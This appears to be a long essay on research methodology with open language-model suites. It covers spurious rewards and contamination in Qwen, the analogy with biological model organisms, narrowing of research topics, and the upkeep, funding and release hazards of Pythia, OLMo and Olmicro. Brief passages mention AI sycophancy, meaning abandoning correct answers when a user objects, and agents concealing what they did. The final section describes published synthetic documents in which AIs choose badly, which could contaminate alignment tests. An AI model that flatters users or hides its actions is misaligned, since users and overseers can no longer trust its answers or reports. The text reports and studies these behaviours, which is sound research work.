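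### Random rewards and Qwen

A well-known result in reinforcement learning shows the risk of relying on one model family. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
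| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Shao and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen mathematics model and eight general-purpose models. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly did not improve or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Models from the same family tended to respond alike, so a second Qwen model would have seemed to confirm the result independently while testing it only weakly. The team then tried two published methods that train models with very little feedback. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on other families.

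#### Why the coin flip worked

One explanation is that the training algorithm limits how far a single update can move each token's probability, typically to within 20 percent of the old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this limit can favor what the model already does. If a token has a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel. If it has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only downward pushes are limited. Even random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely.

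Shao and colleagues argue that one of the habits this strengthens in Qwen is useful. The model often writes Python code while reasoning, although it cannot run the code. It did so in 65 percent of its answers before training and in over 90 percent afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 percent. If those accuracy rates had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have raised the score by only about 11.5 points, roughly half the gain from the coin flip, so more frequent code is probably not the whole explanation.

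Wu and colleagues point to contamination, meaning that the model had trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent, without having seen the full question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized many MATH-500 problems. On this account, random rewards help the model retrieve answers it has already memorized.

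To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards did not reliably help, and rewards for wrong answers severely damaged it. They conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains. The test does not fully support that conclusion, because random rewards would have done little on the harder problems with or without contamination. The tokens in Qwen's answers to those problems typically had a probability of around 0.5, where the limit on updates has little effect. The two explanations are also compatible, since contamination may have made the right answers likely in the first place.

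Other evidence suggests that memorization explains much of the effect but not all. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition held after the models' training data was collected, rewarding something other than correct answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, explain how random rewards could help without contamination. Mao and colleagues saw occasional large gains on newly generated problems at some OLMo 2 checkpoints.

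The starting score also matters. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template considerably lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model could reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, differed from official or standardized results for the same models.

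*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different models, prompts and limits on updates. Outsiders also can't test the contamination explanation directly because Qwen's training data is closed.

#### What one family would have taught

The Qwen gain did not depend on a particular random seed, so a team could have reproduced it many times on Qwen and wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning needs no real feedback. Working only on the finished OLMo 2 base model would have led a team to conclude, also wrongly, that random rewards never help. An open pipeline makes such results easier to explain, but results from one model family still may not hold for others.

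The same caution applies to alignment research. Studying only OLMo 3, or only Tülu 3, would have given a clear but misleading answer about how DPO affects sycophancy.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

A study that aims at a general conclusion should vary whatever is likely to differ in the next study. The mouse experiments suggest varying the conditions that affect the result, even when others are easier to change. Adding seeds to a single model family is a little like varying only the mice's age and cage furniture.

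| Vary | What it guards against | A reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Family | An effect that depends on one developer's pretraining text or earlier post-training | Three families without a common base model or teacher |
| Data | An accidental feature of one dataset, such as leaked test problems | Two datasets built for the same purpose, and a test newer than the models |
| Seed | Chance differences between runs | Two seeds in each family |
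| Grader | A result that depends on one judge's definition or one prompt format | Two judges on the same saved answers, and a second prompt format |

The deliberate change, the number of examples, the amount of training and the test questions should stay the same everywhere. Within each pair of changed and unchanged models, the seed and data order should match too. The learning rate can vary, because a value that suits one model family may ruin training for another, but researchers can fix the procedure for choosing it.

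Every judge also has to score every model. If one judge graded the changed models and another the unchanged ones, nobody could separate the effect of the training from the difference between the judges.

Testing a change across three model families, two datasets and two seeds takes 24 training runs, because each combination needs a model with the change and one without it. Adding a second judge requires no more training. A team that can do only half as many runs can use one dataset with the first seed and the other with the second. It then can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the seed, but its average still covers both datasets and both seeds.

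Researchers should report results for each model family as well as the average. If a change raises sycophancy by 20 points in one family and has no effect in four others, the average increase is 4 points, which matches none of the five.

Some questions need only one model family. Banaei and colleagues wanted to know what particular documents had done to OLMo 2, so they kept everything else in its mid-training the same. Variation between families adds no error to that answer, but it would matter to someone who used the result to estimate how strongly language models in general retain a document they have trained on once.

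## How common research objects narrow or widen what is studied

Narrowing limits which questions researchers ask. It is separate from the standardization fallacy, which concerns how widely their answers hold. Suppose a hundred teams used Olmo 3 7B to study a hundred different questions, and none of their findings held in another model family. The field would be broad, but its results would not generalize. If every team instead studied when stereotypes appear during training, and got the same result in ten model families, the results would generalize well, but the field would be narrow, with topics such as deception left unstudied.

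Testing more model families therefore does not prevent narrowing. Biologists have worried about narrowing for decades, and some have tried to measure it.

### The right organism for the question

In 1929 the Danish physiologist August Krogh wrote that for many problems there is an animal, or a few animals, in which the problem is most convenient to study. *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) gives the example of the frog, whose lungs are simpler than a mammal's but similar enough to show how breathing works. *Biologists should embrace Earth's biodiversity as a library of solutions* (Gallant, 2025) gives a more recent example, in which diabetes researchers studied the Gila monster, a lizard that keeps its blood sugar stable through long fasts, and obtained exendin-4, which doctors now use to treat type 2 diabetes.

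Ankeny and Leonelli call an animal chosen in this way an experimental organism. Their term "model organism" also implies a way of working, in which researchers from many disciplines study the whole organism, standardize its strains and combine their findings, hoping eventually to compare it with other species. Their book *Model Organisms* (2020) adds that this work depends on stock centers, conferences and databases devoted to the species. The original choice of species may owe a lot to luck. Researchers who study thale cress, a small plant widely used in genetics, have called its selection "fortunate" because several of its advantages emerged only later.

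Suites of language models differ in a similar way. Hubble, with its randomly inserted texts, resembles an experimental organism for studying memorization. Pythia and OLMo are closer to model organisms, because researchers use them to study memorization, bias, arithmetic and much else, and later studies can build on earlier ones.

### Why researchers converge

*How to choose your research organism*, by Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues, lists twenty criteria that biologists use. An organism does better on several of them, including previous use, available methods and community support, as more laboratories adopt it, so a small early lead can grow.

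Suppose a question takes 14 weeks to study in mice and 10 weeks in a better-suited species, but that species has no genetic tools and building them would take 60 weeks. A laboratory working alone would finish sooner with mice. Sixteen laboratories with similar questions would save 64 weeks in total by sharing the new tools, more than the 60 weeks needed to build them, but no laboratory gains by building them alone. If they all use mice, they still study their original questions, only in a less suitable animal. The range of questions starts to narrow when a laboratory drops a question that it cannot study in mice at all for one that it can.

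Grant reviewers can add to the pressure. Gallant argues that researchers who work on the usual species dominate US grant panels. Ankeny and Leonelli describe competitive grant systems that push scientists either to use a recognized model organism or to claim that theirs is one. Around 2000, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a list of model organisms that eventually grew to thirteen species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a place on the list brought status and federal money. Scientists soon proposed many more candidates, and by 2010 laboratory manuals covered "emerging" model organisms such as the honeybee, the yam and the wallaby.

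Newcomers also have practical reasons to choose a well-supported species. Gallant, who has spent two decades studying less common ones, reports that researchers often know little about the animals' life histories, struggle to keep them, lack reagents and work in isolation. His article is an opinion piece calling for more funding for such work, but the criteria that Dietrich and colleagues gathered from scientific papers, interviews and fieldwork make these difficulties plausible.

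Researchers can converge on a few species without an official list. *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* (2007) counted the organisms in developmental biology papers from five years between 1965 and 2005. Interest fell smoothly from the most popular species to the least, with no gap separating "model organisms" from the rest. A curve like this could arise if researchers tend to choose species that earlier researchers studied, although other processes can also produce one.

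### Four species in neuroscience

*The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms* (Farris, 2020) counted US grants and papers in neuroscience and animal behavior, comparing four species with advanced genetic tools (the mouse, zebrafish, fruit fly and roundworm *C. elegans*) with all other organisms.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, made 200 grants in this field in 1997 and 70 in 2017. The four species' share rose from 17 percent to almost 28 percent. That works out to a fall from about 34 grants to about 20 for the four species, and from about 166 to about 50 for all other organisms. The decline for the four species was too uneven for Farris to find a significant trend. Their share rose because grants for other organisms fell faster.

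Papers followed a different pattern. Between 1997 and 2017, the annual number of US papers on fruit flies in this field rose from 53 to 106, while the number on all other insects fell from 28 to 16. The fruit fly's share of insect papers rose from 65 to 87 percent. Most of this increase came from growth in fruit fly research, since the share would still have reached 79 percent if papers on other insects had stayed at 28.

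Farris found that the shift in papers began before the shift in grants at either NSF or NIH, and concluded that researchers, peer reviewers or editors started it and funders then reinforced it. Outside the United States, papers on less common fish and insects did not decline significantly, though the decline for fish came close (p = 0.06). The results are therefore only weak evidence that the United States is different.

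Other counts seem to conflict on whether the range of organisms studied has narrowed. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* (2026) cites a 2014 study in which model organisms accounted for about half of articles in the 1960s and 1970s and three-quarters from 1990 onward. But *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* reports that the variety of organisms has increased substantially since 1975.

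A growing field can devote a larger share of its papers to one species while also studying more of the others. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 50 on mice and 5 on each of ten other species. Later it publishes 400 a year, 300 on mice and 5 on each of twenty other species. The mouse's share has risen from 50 to 75 percent, but the number of other species and the number of papers on them have both doubled. Counting the papers on other species is therefore a better way to check whether that research is disappearing than looking at the mouse's share, which can be misleading.

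Critics say that model organisms are "swamping out" other research. Ankeny and Leonelli reply in their book that publication data tend not to support this. According to *Model organism databases*, the same 2014 study found that recognition as a model organism did not necessarily bring more papers. The three-quarters share also dates from about a decade before the NIH list, so the list cannot have caused it. Farris's insect papers are better evidence of a real decline because their number fell as well as their share, but there were few of them.

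### When engineered mice became easier to get

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied a sudden change in access to two kinds of engineered mice whose patents were controlled by the chemical company DuPont. In Cre-lox mice, researchers can switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. DuPont's license required academics to report their progress every year, limited the sharing of mice between laboratories and entitled the company to revenue from any resulting commercial product.

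In 1998 and 1999, NIH reached agreements with DuPont that gave academics a simple, free license and allowed the Jackson Laboratory to distribute the mice. Access to "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene, did not change. They were already openly available because the University of Utah did not enforce its patent.

Murray and colleagues linked 2,171 mice to the articles that first described them. The agreements covered 130 of these mice, and the other 2,041, mostly knock-outs, served as controls. They compared the change in citations for the covered mice with the change for the controls, as Furman and Stern had done with cell collections. They also checked whether each citing paper's senior author, institution, journal and keywords had appeared in earlier papers that cited the same mouse.

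Citations to the affected mice rose by 30 percent relative to the controls. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43 percent after that. The table shows where the growth came from.

| Feature of the citing papers | New for that mouse | Seen before for that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% (borderline) |
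| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords | +26% | −8% (not significant) |

New keywords became more frequent, but familiar ones did not. If researchers had simply published more papers without changing direction, both should have become more frequent. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that researchers used the mice to study new topics.

The size of the immediate effect is less certain. Aghion's lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016) include a version of the analysis that allows a separate trend for the affected mice. In that version, citations rose by about 15 percent at first, which was only borderline significant, and the effect then grew by about 5 percent a year. The Cre-lox results are also based on only 28 mice.

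Even so, the two agreements increased different kinds of research, in each case the kind that the old restrictions had discouraged most. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. After the agreement, citations in basic research journals rose by 120 percent and citations in applied journals did not change. Onco mice had already been available from the Jackson Laboratory, but researchers who used them for applied work risked a claim from DuPont. For these mice, citations in applied journals rose by 57 percent, with no significant change in basic ones.

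The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary of the published version, argues that high costs favor familiar work. A laboratory that already has a mouse can continue in its specialty, but a newcomer with an unusual idea will hesitate to pay a large fee for an experiment that may lead nowhere. The summary adds that the agreements did not seem to discourage scientists from creating new mice of these kinds.

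#### Open access and a single standard

These results come from a case where many research objects became easier to get, so they do not show what happens when everyone uses the same one. By 1998, scientists had described more than 200 different Cre-lox and Onco mice, and the agreements did not favor any of them over the others.

Every animal in the study was also a mouse. If a researcher switched from rats to a Cre-lox mouse, that mouse would gain a new author, and probably new keywords, in the study's counts. Mouse research would look more diverse even though one fewer laboratory was working on rats. Murray and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Farris's, because easier access can widen the range of questions studied with one organism while drawing researchers away from others.

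The same distinction applies to language models. By releasing Olmo 3's checkpoints, Ai2 makes some research cheaper and leaves researchers free to use other models. If reviewers began to expect Olmo 3 results in every paper on training, they would be imposing a standard. The mouse agreements support the release but not that expectation.

### Concentration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers also concentrate on a few shared datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) examined which datasets papers mention. In every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. In robotics, nearly half used KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car.

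*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that, among language datasets whose first results appeared in 2018, the most popular 22 percent were used as much as the other 78 percent combined. Across datasets of all ages, the top 10 percent were used as much as the rest combined. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found similar concentration in a survey of 517 papers on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. Those papers used 270 datasets, a few of them heavily and many rarely.

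Research on language models shows the same pattern. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax. Google's BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, supplied 30 percent of the results, or 58 percent with its variants included. Google had released BERT's finished weights but not an open training pipeline. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's popularity to its early availability, good performance and usefulness for many questions. Its dominance faded as researchers turned to models that predict the next token.

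The same review found that the range of questions was narrow too. Most of the papers studied topics such as parts of speech and subject-verb agreement, which existing tools measure easily, especially in English. Far fewer studied negation or ellipsis (the omission of words that a reader can supply). The available tests seem a more likely cause of this imbalance than BERT's popularity, because researchers could have tested BERT on ellipsis too.

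Use of closed models is even more concentrated. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found 20,575 papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 95 percent of which used one from OpenAI. *Modelpedia* (2026) examined papers from ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, and found that studies that intervened in a model mostly used open ones. Researchers cannot change anything inside a closed model, so they are largely limited to studying correlations. Releasing even just the finished weights therefore widens the range of questions they can study.

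### What Pythia and OLMo make easy to study

Pythia and OLMo have made some questions much cheaper to study than others.

| Easier with Pythia or OLMo | Missing from both |
|---|---|
| When a skill or bias appears in pretraining | Abilities that appear only in models much larger than 32 billion parameters |
| Whether a public document left a trace in the model | What a company's private data, such as its users' conversations, taught a model |
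| How SFT, DPO and RLVR change a model's answers | How long agentic training, in which a model learns to carry out extended tasks with tools, changes its conduct |
| Whether an assistant gives up a correct answer when a user objects | Whether an agent conceals what it did during hours of work |

The questions in the left column mostly concern short texts that researchers can score automatically. A field that studied only those questions could miss something important about alignment. For example, Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems made no significant difference when OpenAI tested a larger model as an agent, so multiple-choice answers alone would have given too favorable a view of them.

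The suites have also let researchers study new questions, such as whether an early checkpoint predicts what the finished model will memorize, or how strong a trace a document leaves in a model on average. Similarly, the Cre-lox agreement led to more basic research with mice that had been hard to get.

### Do suites cause narrowing, or do cost and funding?

Alignment researchers may neglect the questions on the right because suites draw them to the ones on the left, or because few can afford to study them. If suites are the main cause, research should be only weakly concentrated where no suite exists, and work on the neglected questions should fall after a suite appears. If cost is the main cause, research should be concentrated with or without suites, and should become more varied when it gets cheaper.

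The evidence so far suggests that cost influences what researchers study more than shared suites do. Researchers concentrated on BERT, OpenAI's models and a few datasets without a reference suite prompting them to. Most academics could not have afforded to train very large models or long-running agents even if Pythia had never existed. Private data is out of reach because outsiders need a company's permission to study it, not because of cost.

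Cheap DNA sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR have also let biologists work on many more organisms and wild strains (Dinneen, 2021, *The wild frontier of model organism research*). In 2001, researchers could choose from 36 strains of *C. elegans*, and almost all earlier work had used a single strain from a compost pile in Bristol. By 2021, the geneticist Erik Andersen's free collection held more than 1,000 strains.

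Andersen's team used that collection to study the effects of etoposide, a chemotherapy drug. Worms of the standard laboratory strain would all have seemed to respond alike, but the wild strains differed, and the team traced the difference to one gene. The related human proteins helped explain why the drug can harm a patient's heart but not the lungs. A shared resource can therefore widen research if it includes enough variety.

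The evidence is mixed on whether funders narrow the range of organisms studied. *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* suggests that NIH-funded work may use a considerably narrower range than biomedical research as a whole. NIH's funding choices could explain the difference, but NIH may also attract researchers who already prefer the standard species. Farris found that papers shifted before grants did, which is evidence that funders did not start the change.

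Cost and suites are also not entirely separate explanations, because a suite affects research partly by making some questions cheaper to study. Even without pressure from reviewers, a doctoral student who might have trained a small agent could instead trace a habit through Olmo 3's checkpoints, because the models already exist and the project is more likely to finish on time. How much this narrows research depends on what the suite's users would otherwise have studied.

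Researchers could adapt Murray and colleagues' design to test whether a suite diverts people from other topics or only adds research. They would compare people who adopted a suite with similar people who did not, counting each group's papers on topics the suite does not support, such as agents, before and after its release. The adopters' output on agents should fall relative to the other group's if the suite diverts people, and follow the same trend if it only adds research. But some people may adopt a suite because they have already lost interest in agents. A stronger test would be to choose applicants by lottery to receive computing time and technical help with the suite, then compare what the winners and losers went on to study.

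## Who keeps a suite alive, and when it should be replaced

Someone has to maintain a suite for years after its release. A team that starts a project on a suite today may need the same files in four years to answer a reviewer or extend a result. By then the developer may have corrected the files, moved them or stopped answering questions about them.

### Corrections and losses

EleutherAI kept revising Pythia after an early version was in use. The change log, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, starts in January 2023, when EleutherAI renamed the models to reflect a different way of counting parameters and replaced one that a typo had made smaller than intended. In April, EleutherAI released a retrained version of the whole suite.

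EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card lists the flaws in the first version of the suite. Three of the model sizes had trained with batches twice as large as the others. The learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its starting value in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but to zero in the two largest. Using different learning-rate schedules is a bad mistake in a suite built for comparing sizes, because it mixes the effect of the schedule with the effect of size. EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark scores between the two versions.

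The old models are still online under the label "v0", so readers can check earlier papers against the models those papers used. They need the documentation to do this, because EleutherAI renumbered some checkpoint files so that the same label always means the same amount of training text. In three of the v0 sizes, the checkpoint labeled step 1,000 comes from step 500.

Some corrections concern only the measurements. *OLMo 2 32B* reports better safety scores for the 7B and 13B assistants than Ai2 originally published, because Ai2's evaluation software had a bug.

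Files can also disappear. In *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*, GitHub user rahuln (2025) wanted to resume training from early checkpoints of Ai2's first 7-billion-parameter model but could not find the optimizer states. A project member replied that they had been deleted by mistake, and restored the first five checkpoints about two weeks later.

Biologists guard against this kind of loss by keeping copies in several places. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* (McCluskey, Boundy-Mills and colleagues, 2017) cites a rule that new type strains, the specimens that define what a species name means, must go to at least three public collections in at least two countries. The paper adds that collections could not cope if the rule covered every modified strain. The same limit seems sensible for models. The official checkpoints and training states need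 three archives, but few fine-tuned versions do, and Hugging Face lists 220 of those for Pythia-70M alone.

A suite's software also goes out of date. Ai2 has marked the code repository for its first models, *OLMo*, as outdated and inactive, and sends users to a newer one. Google's reproduction of Olmo 3 7B in its own software helps because it gives that recipe a second working implementation.

### What training and storage cost

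Ai2 gives training times for the smallest and largest Olmicro models, and Tice and colleagues give the cost of one of their 6.9-billion-parameter runs.

| Run | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M, pretraining | 8 B300 GPUs, about a day | 8 × 24 = 192 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 16 machines with 8 B300 GPUs each, about a week | 16 × 8 × 168 ≈ 21,500 |
| One 6.9B model by Tice and colleagues | H100 GPUs | About 20,000 |

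The last two figures are similar, but they are hours on different chips. The Olmicro run took nearly four times as much computation, by the usual rough measure of parameters multiplied by tokens. The B300 is the newer and faster chip.

The largest Olmicro model is ten times the size of the smallest but took about 112 times as much compute to train. Ai2 increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the size. A 27-billion-parameter model trained by the same rule would need about 50 trillion tokens and more than 2 million B300-hours. Olmo 3 32B is larger, but pretraining it took just under a million GPU-hours because Ai2 used only 5.5 trillion tokens. Anyone extending Olmicro to 27 billion parameters will probably have to use fewer tokens per parameter than the rule requires.

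Final runs also account for only part of the compute. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 percent of a training effort, which would mean about 4.6 hours of trials for every hour of the final run. Published trials and checkpoints save others from repeating this work. Tice and colleagues reused pretrained weights from an earlier project, Deep Ignorance, for their unfiltered model. Since pretraining accounts for 500 of the 550 billion tokens in a run, this saved them roughly 18,000 H100-hours.

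Storage is cheap by comparison, at least for small models. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of Pythia's largest model takes up about 24 gigabytes, and all 154 checkpoints of all 16 models about 15 terabytes. Full training states would take about six times as much, or 91 terabytes, assuming four bytes each for every weight and its two running averages. EleutherAI published optimizer states only for the final step, citing their size and low expected demand, and asked anyone who wanted the others to email. Access to those therefore depends on someone continuing to answer requests.

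Ai2's archive is much larger. In August 2026 Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes and lifted its usual limits on download speed. That is enough storage to hold Pythia's weights more than a hundred times. Keeping its releases available takes dedicated storage and bandwidth, according to Ai2 (2026), which now depends on one company, Hugging Face, for much of both.

### Keeping Pythia after Olmicro

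Pythia's weakness on academic questions and its 2,048-token context limit are good reasons to start new projects with a different suite. Still, Hugging Face counted 526,447 downloads of Pythia-70M in one month in mid-2026. Many of those downloads were probably automated or repeated, so the count is a poor measure of how many researchers use the model.

Better evidence comes from what people do with the suite. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints alongside checkpoints from OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Eleven of the 27 come from the first 512 steps, while the study's earliest trained Olmo checkpoints come from step 1,000. Eichin and colleagues found that memorized text separated from other text in Pythia 1B at about step 256. Olmicro's checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart, are too far apart to show such a change. Researchers could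 rerun the start of Olmicro's training and save checkpoints more often. Ai2 did this for an older model and described it in *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*.

Olmicro also stops at 2.7 billion parameters, just below the size at which Pythia's accuracy began to correlate with how often terms appear in the training data. Olmicro's largest model trained on far more text than Pythia, so it may show the same correlation, but someone still needs to test this.

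Living collections in biology keep old strains and add new ones. McCluskey and colleagues cite the DNA repeats now called CRISPR as an example of what old strains can yield. Researchers first noticed the repeats in a mutant bacterium derived from strains held by the *E. coli* Genetic Stock Center. Users sometimes replace a strain, too. Since the mid-1940s, drug makers have used a *Penicillium* strain from a US government collection for large-scale antibiotic production, instead of Alexander Fleming's original.

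Preserving a model suite is different from supporting it. Preserving Pythia means storing some terabytes of files and keeping them correctly labeled. Supporting it means answering questions, fixing code and making new checkpoints on request, as EleutherAI did in November 2023 when it added models with 14 and 31 million parameters. A developer can reasonably end support once most new research questions require abilities the old models lack, such as following instructions or handling long documents, but rarely has a good reason to delete the files.

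Researchers who move to a new suite should first try to replicate some of the old suite's main findings on it, so they know which earlier results they can interpret alongside new ones.

### Who pays for Olmo

Stock centers show how insecure long-term funding can be. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported the Fungal Genetics Stock Center from 1961 to 2014. By 2017 the center, which held 25,000 strains and other materials, relied on its host university and user fees. McCluskey and colleagues warn that if collections have to recover their costs through fees, only well-funded laboratories will be able to afford verified material. They run such collections, so they have an interest in the argument, but charging for checkpoints would also price out students and small groups.

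Ai2's largest announced support for open models is a joint award from NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million (Ai2, 2025), an average of about $30 million a year over five years. The award funds Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a program that also covers models for images, video and scientific work. OMAI's computing cluster came online in May 2026.

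Ai2 lost staff despite having funding. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on AI at a larger scale. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He also said that all programs planned for 2026 were fully funded and that work on Olmo would continue. By May at least ten former Ai2 employees had joined Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Ai2's main backer, a foundation created under the instructions of the institute's late founder, Paul Allen, had meanwhile stopped providing an overall annual budget and begun to fund individual proposals.

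This left it unclear whether Ai2 would keep training Olmo models from scratch. A spokesperson told GeekWire that there had been "a small number of departures" and that the mission was unchanged, which did not quite answer the question. Ai2 answered it in October by reporting that the next Olmo was in pretraining. That model combines the kind of layers used in Olmicro with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the model. Ai2 released Olmicro on November 30, the first of four releases it planned for that week.

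There is more reason to worry about post-training. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for Tülu 3 and Olmo, wrote on leaving Ai2 that he had not managed to start another big post-training project after Olmo 3. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he calls Ai2's best work "research infrastructure" and says fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and falling further. Ai2 released no post-trained versions of Olmicro, so it does not close this gap. Researchers can study memorization and early biases on new suites, but those who study how an assistant becomes sycophantic still rely mainly on Olmo 3, whose recipe is a year old.

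### Nvidia and the Swiss universities

Nvidia publishes much larger models than Ai2 does. In its white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it promises to release the weights, the training software, the recipes and all data it has the right to redistribute. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the largest Olmo 3. It lists four released models: the base model, the post-trained model, a compressed copy and a reward model. Researchers can use these to compare behavior before and after post-training as a whole, but not to find when a change occurred during pretraining.

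The next generation, Nemotron 3.5, is harder to use for studying the effects of model size, for the same reason as Gemma 3. Nvidia trained both models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) to imitate the next-larger Nemotron 3 model for a trillion tokens. Nvidia has a commercial reason to release models, since it sells the chips that run them, but it could stop if that reason weakened.

In Switzerland, three public institutions, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), trained Apertus on a national supercomputer and released version 1.5 in July 2026. CSCS (2026) says the team plans regular updates over the coming years. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports four million downloads but continuing weaknesses on key tasks. These weaknesses matter less to researchers than to businesses, because researchers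 can learn more from a mediocre assistant with a complete training record than from a good one without it.

Having several maintainers protects the field if one of them stops, but their model families may not be independent, because they can share training data. Nvidia's datasets make up at least 23 percent of the training mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

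### Hazards of release

A developer that publishes its training data makes it easy for rights holders to find their work in it and bring copyright claims. Nvidia withholds the data it is not allowed to redistribute, so outsiders cannot rerun the training exactly. Comma's developers used only public-domain and openly licensed text. This is legally safer, but such text differs from what most commercial models train on, so findings about the effect of data may carry over less well to those models. According to the announcement *Apertus*, the Swiss developers took account of Swiss copyright and data protection law and still published intermediate checkpoints and documentation of the datasets.

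A claim made after release could also force a developer to remove a book from a published dataset. Deleting the book's tokens would shift all later text into different batches, so no rerun would match the original. Replacing the book with other text of the same length would keep everything else in place. Banaei and colleagues did something similar when they inserted their documents into OLMo 2's data.

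Another hazard is that base models and intermediate checkpoints have usually had no safety training. EleutherAI warns that Pythia may produce harmful or offensive text and is not meant for deployment. To use *Experimental Checkpoints*, a set based on Olmo 3 7B, people must request access, accept liability and agree not to use the models in products. Such terms can prevent careless use but will not stop someone with bad intentions. Pythia offers such a person almost nothing because it contains so little knowledge. That is less true of each more capable suite, so developers need to test every new base model for dangerous abilities before release rather than rely on Pythia's harmless record.

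The third hazard affects research itself, because test questions that a developer publishes can end up in the training data of later models, sometimes reworded. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

Tice and colleagues' release could cause this problem for alignment tests. They published their questions and their data, which includes about 15 million synthetic documents, or 11 billion tokens, on how AI systems act in the situations that most of the questions describe. About half of the documents show the AI choosing badly. If a later model trained on these documents, the test would be a poor guide to its conduct. Developers can put a unique string in every published file so that others can filter those files out,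 but a paraphrase won't contain the string. They can also keep some questions private, but then outsiders cannot check those questions for errors. When a leak happens, researchers can search for the leaked text in Olmo 3's training data, but not in Qwen's or Llama's.
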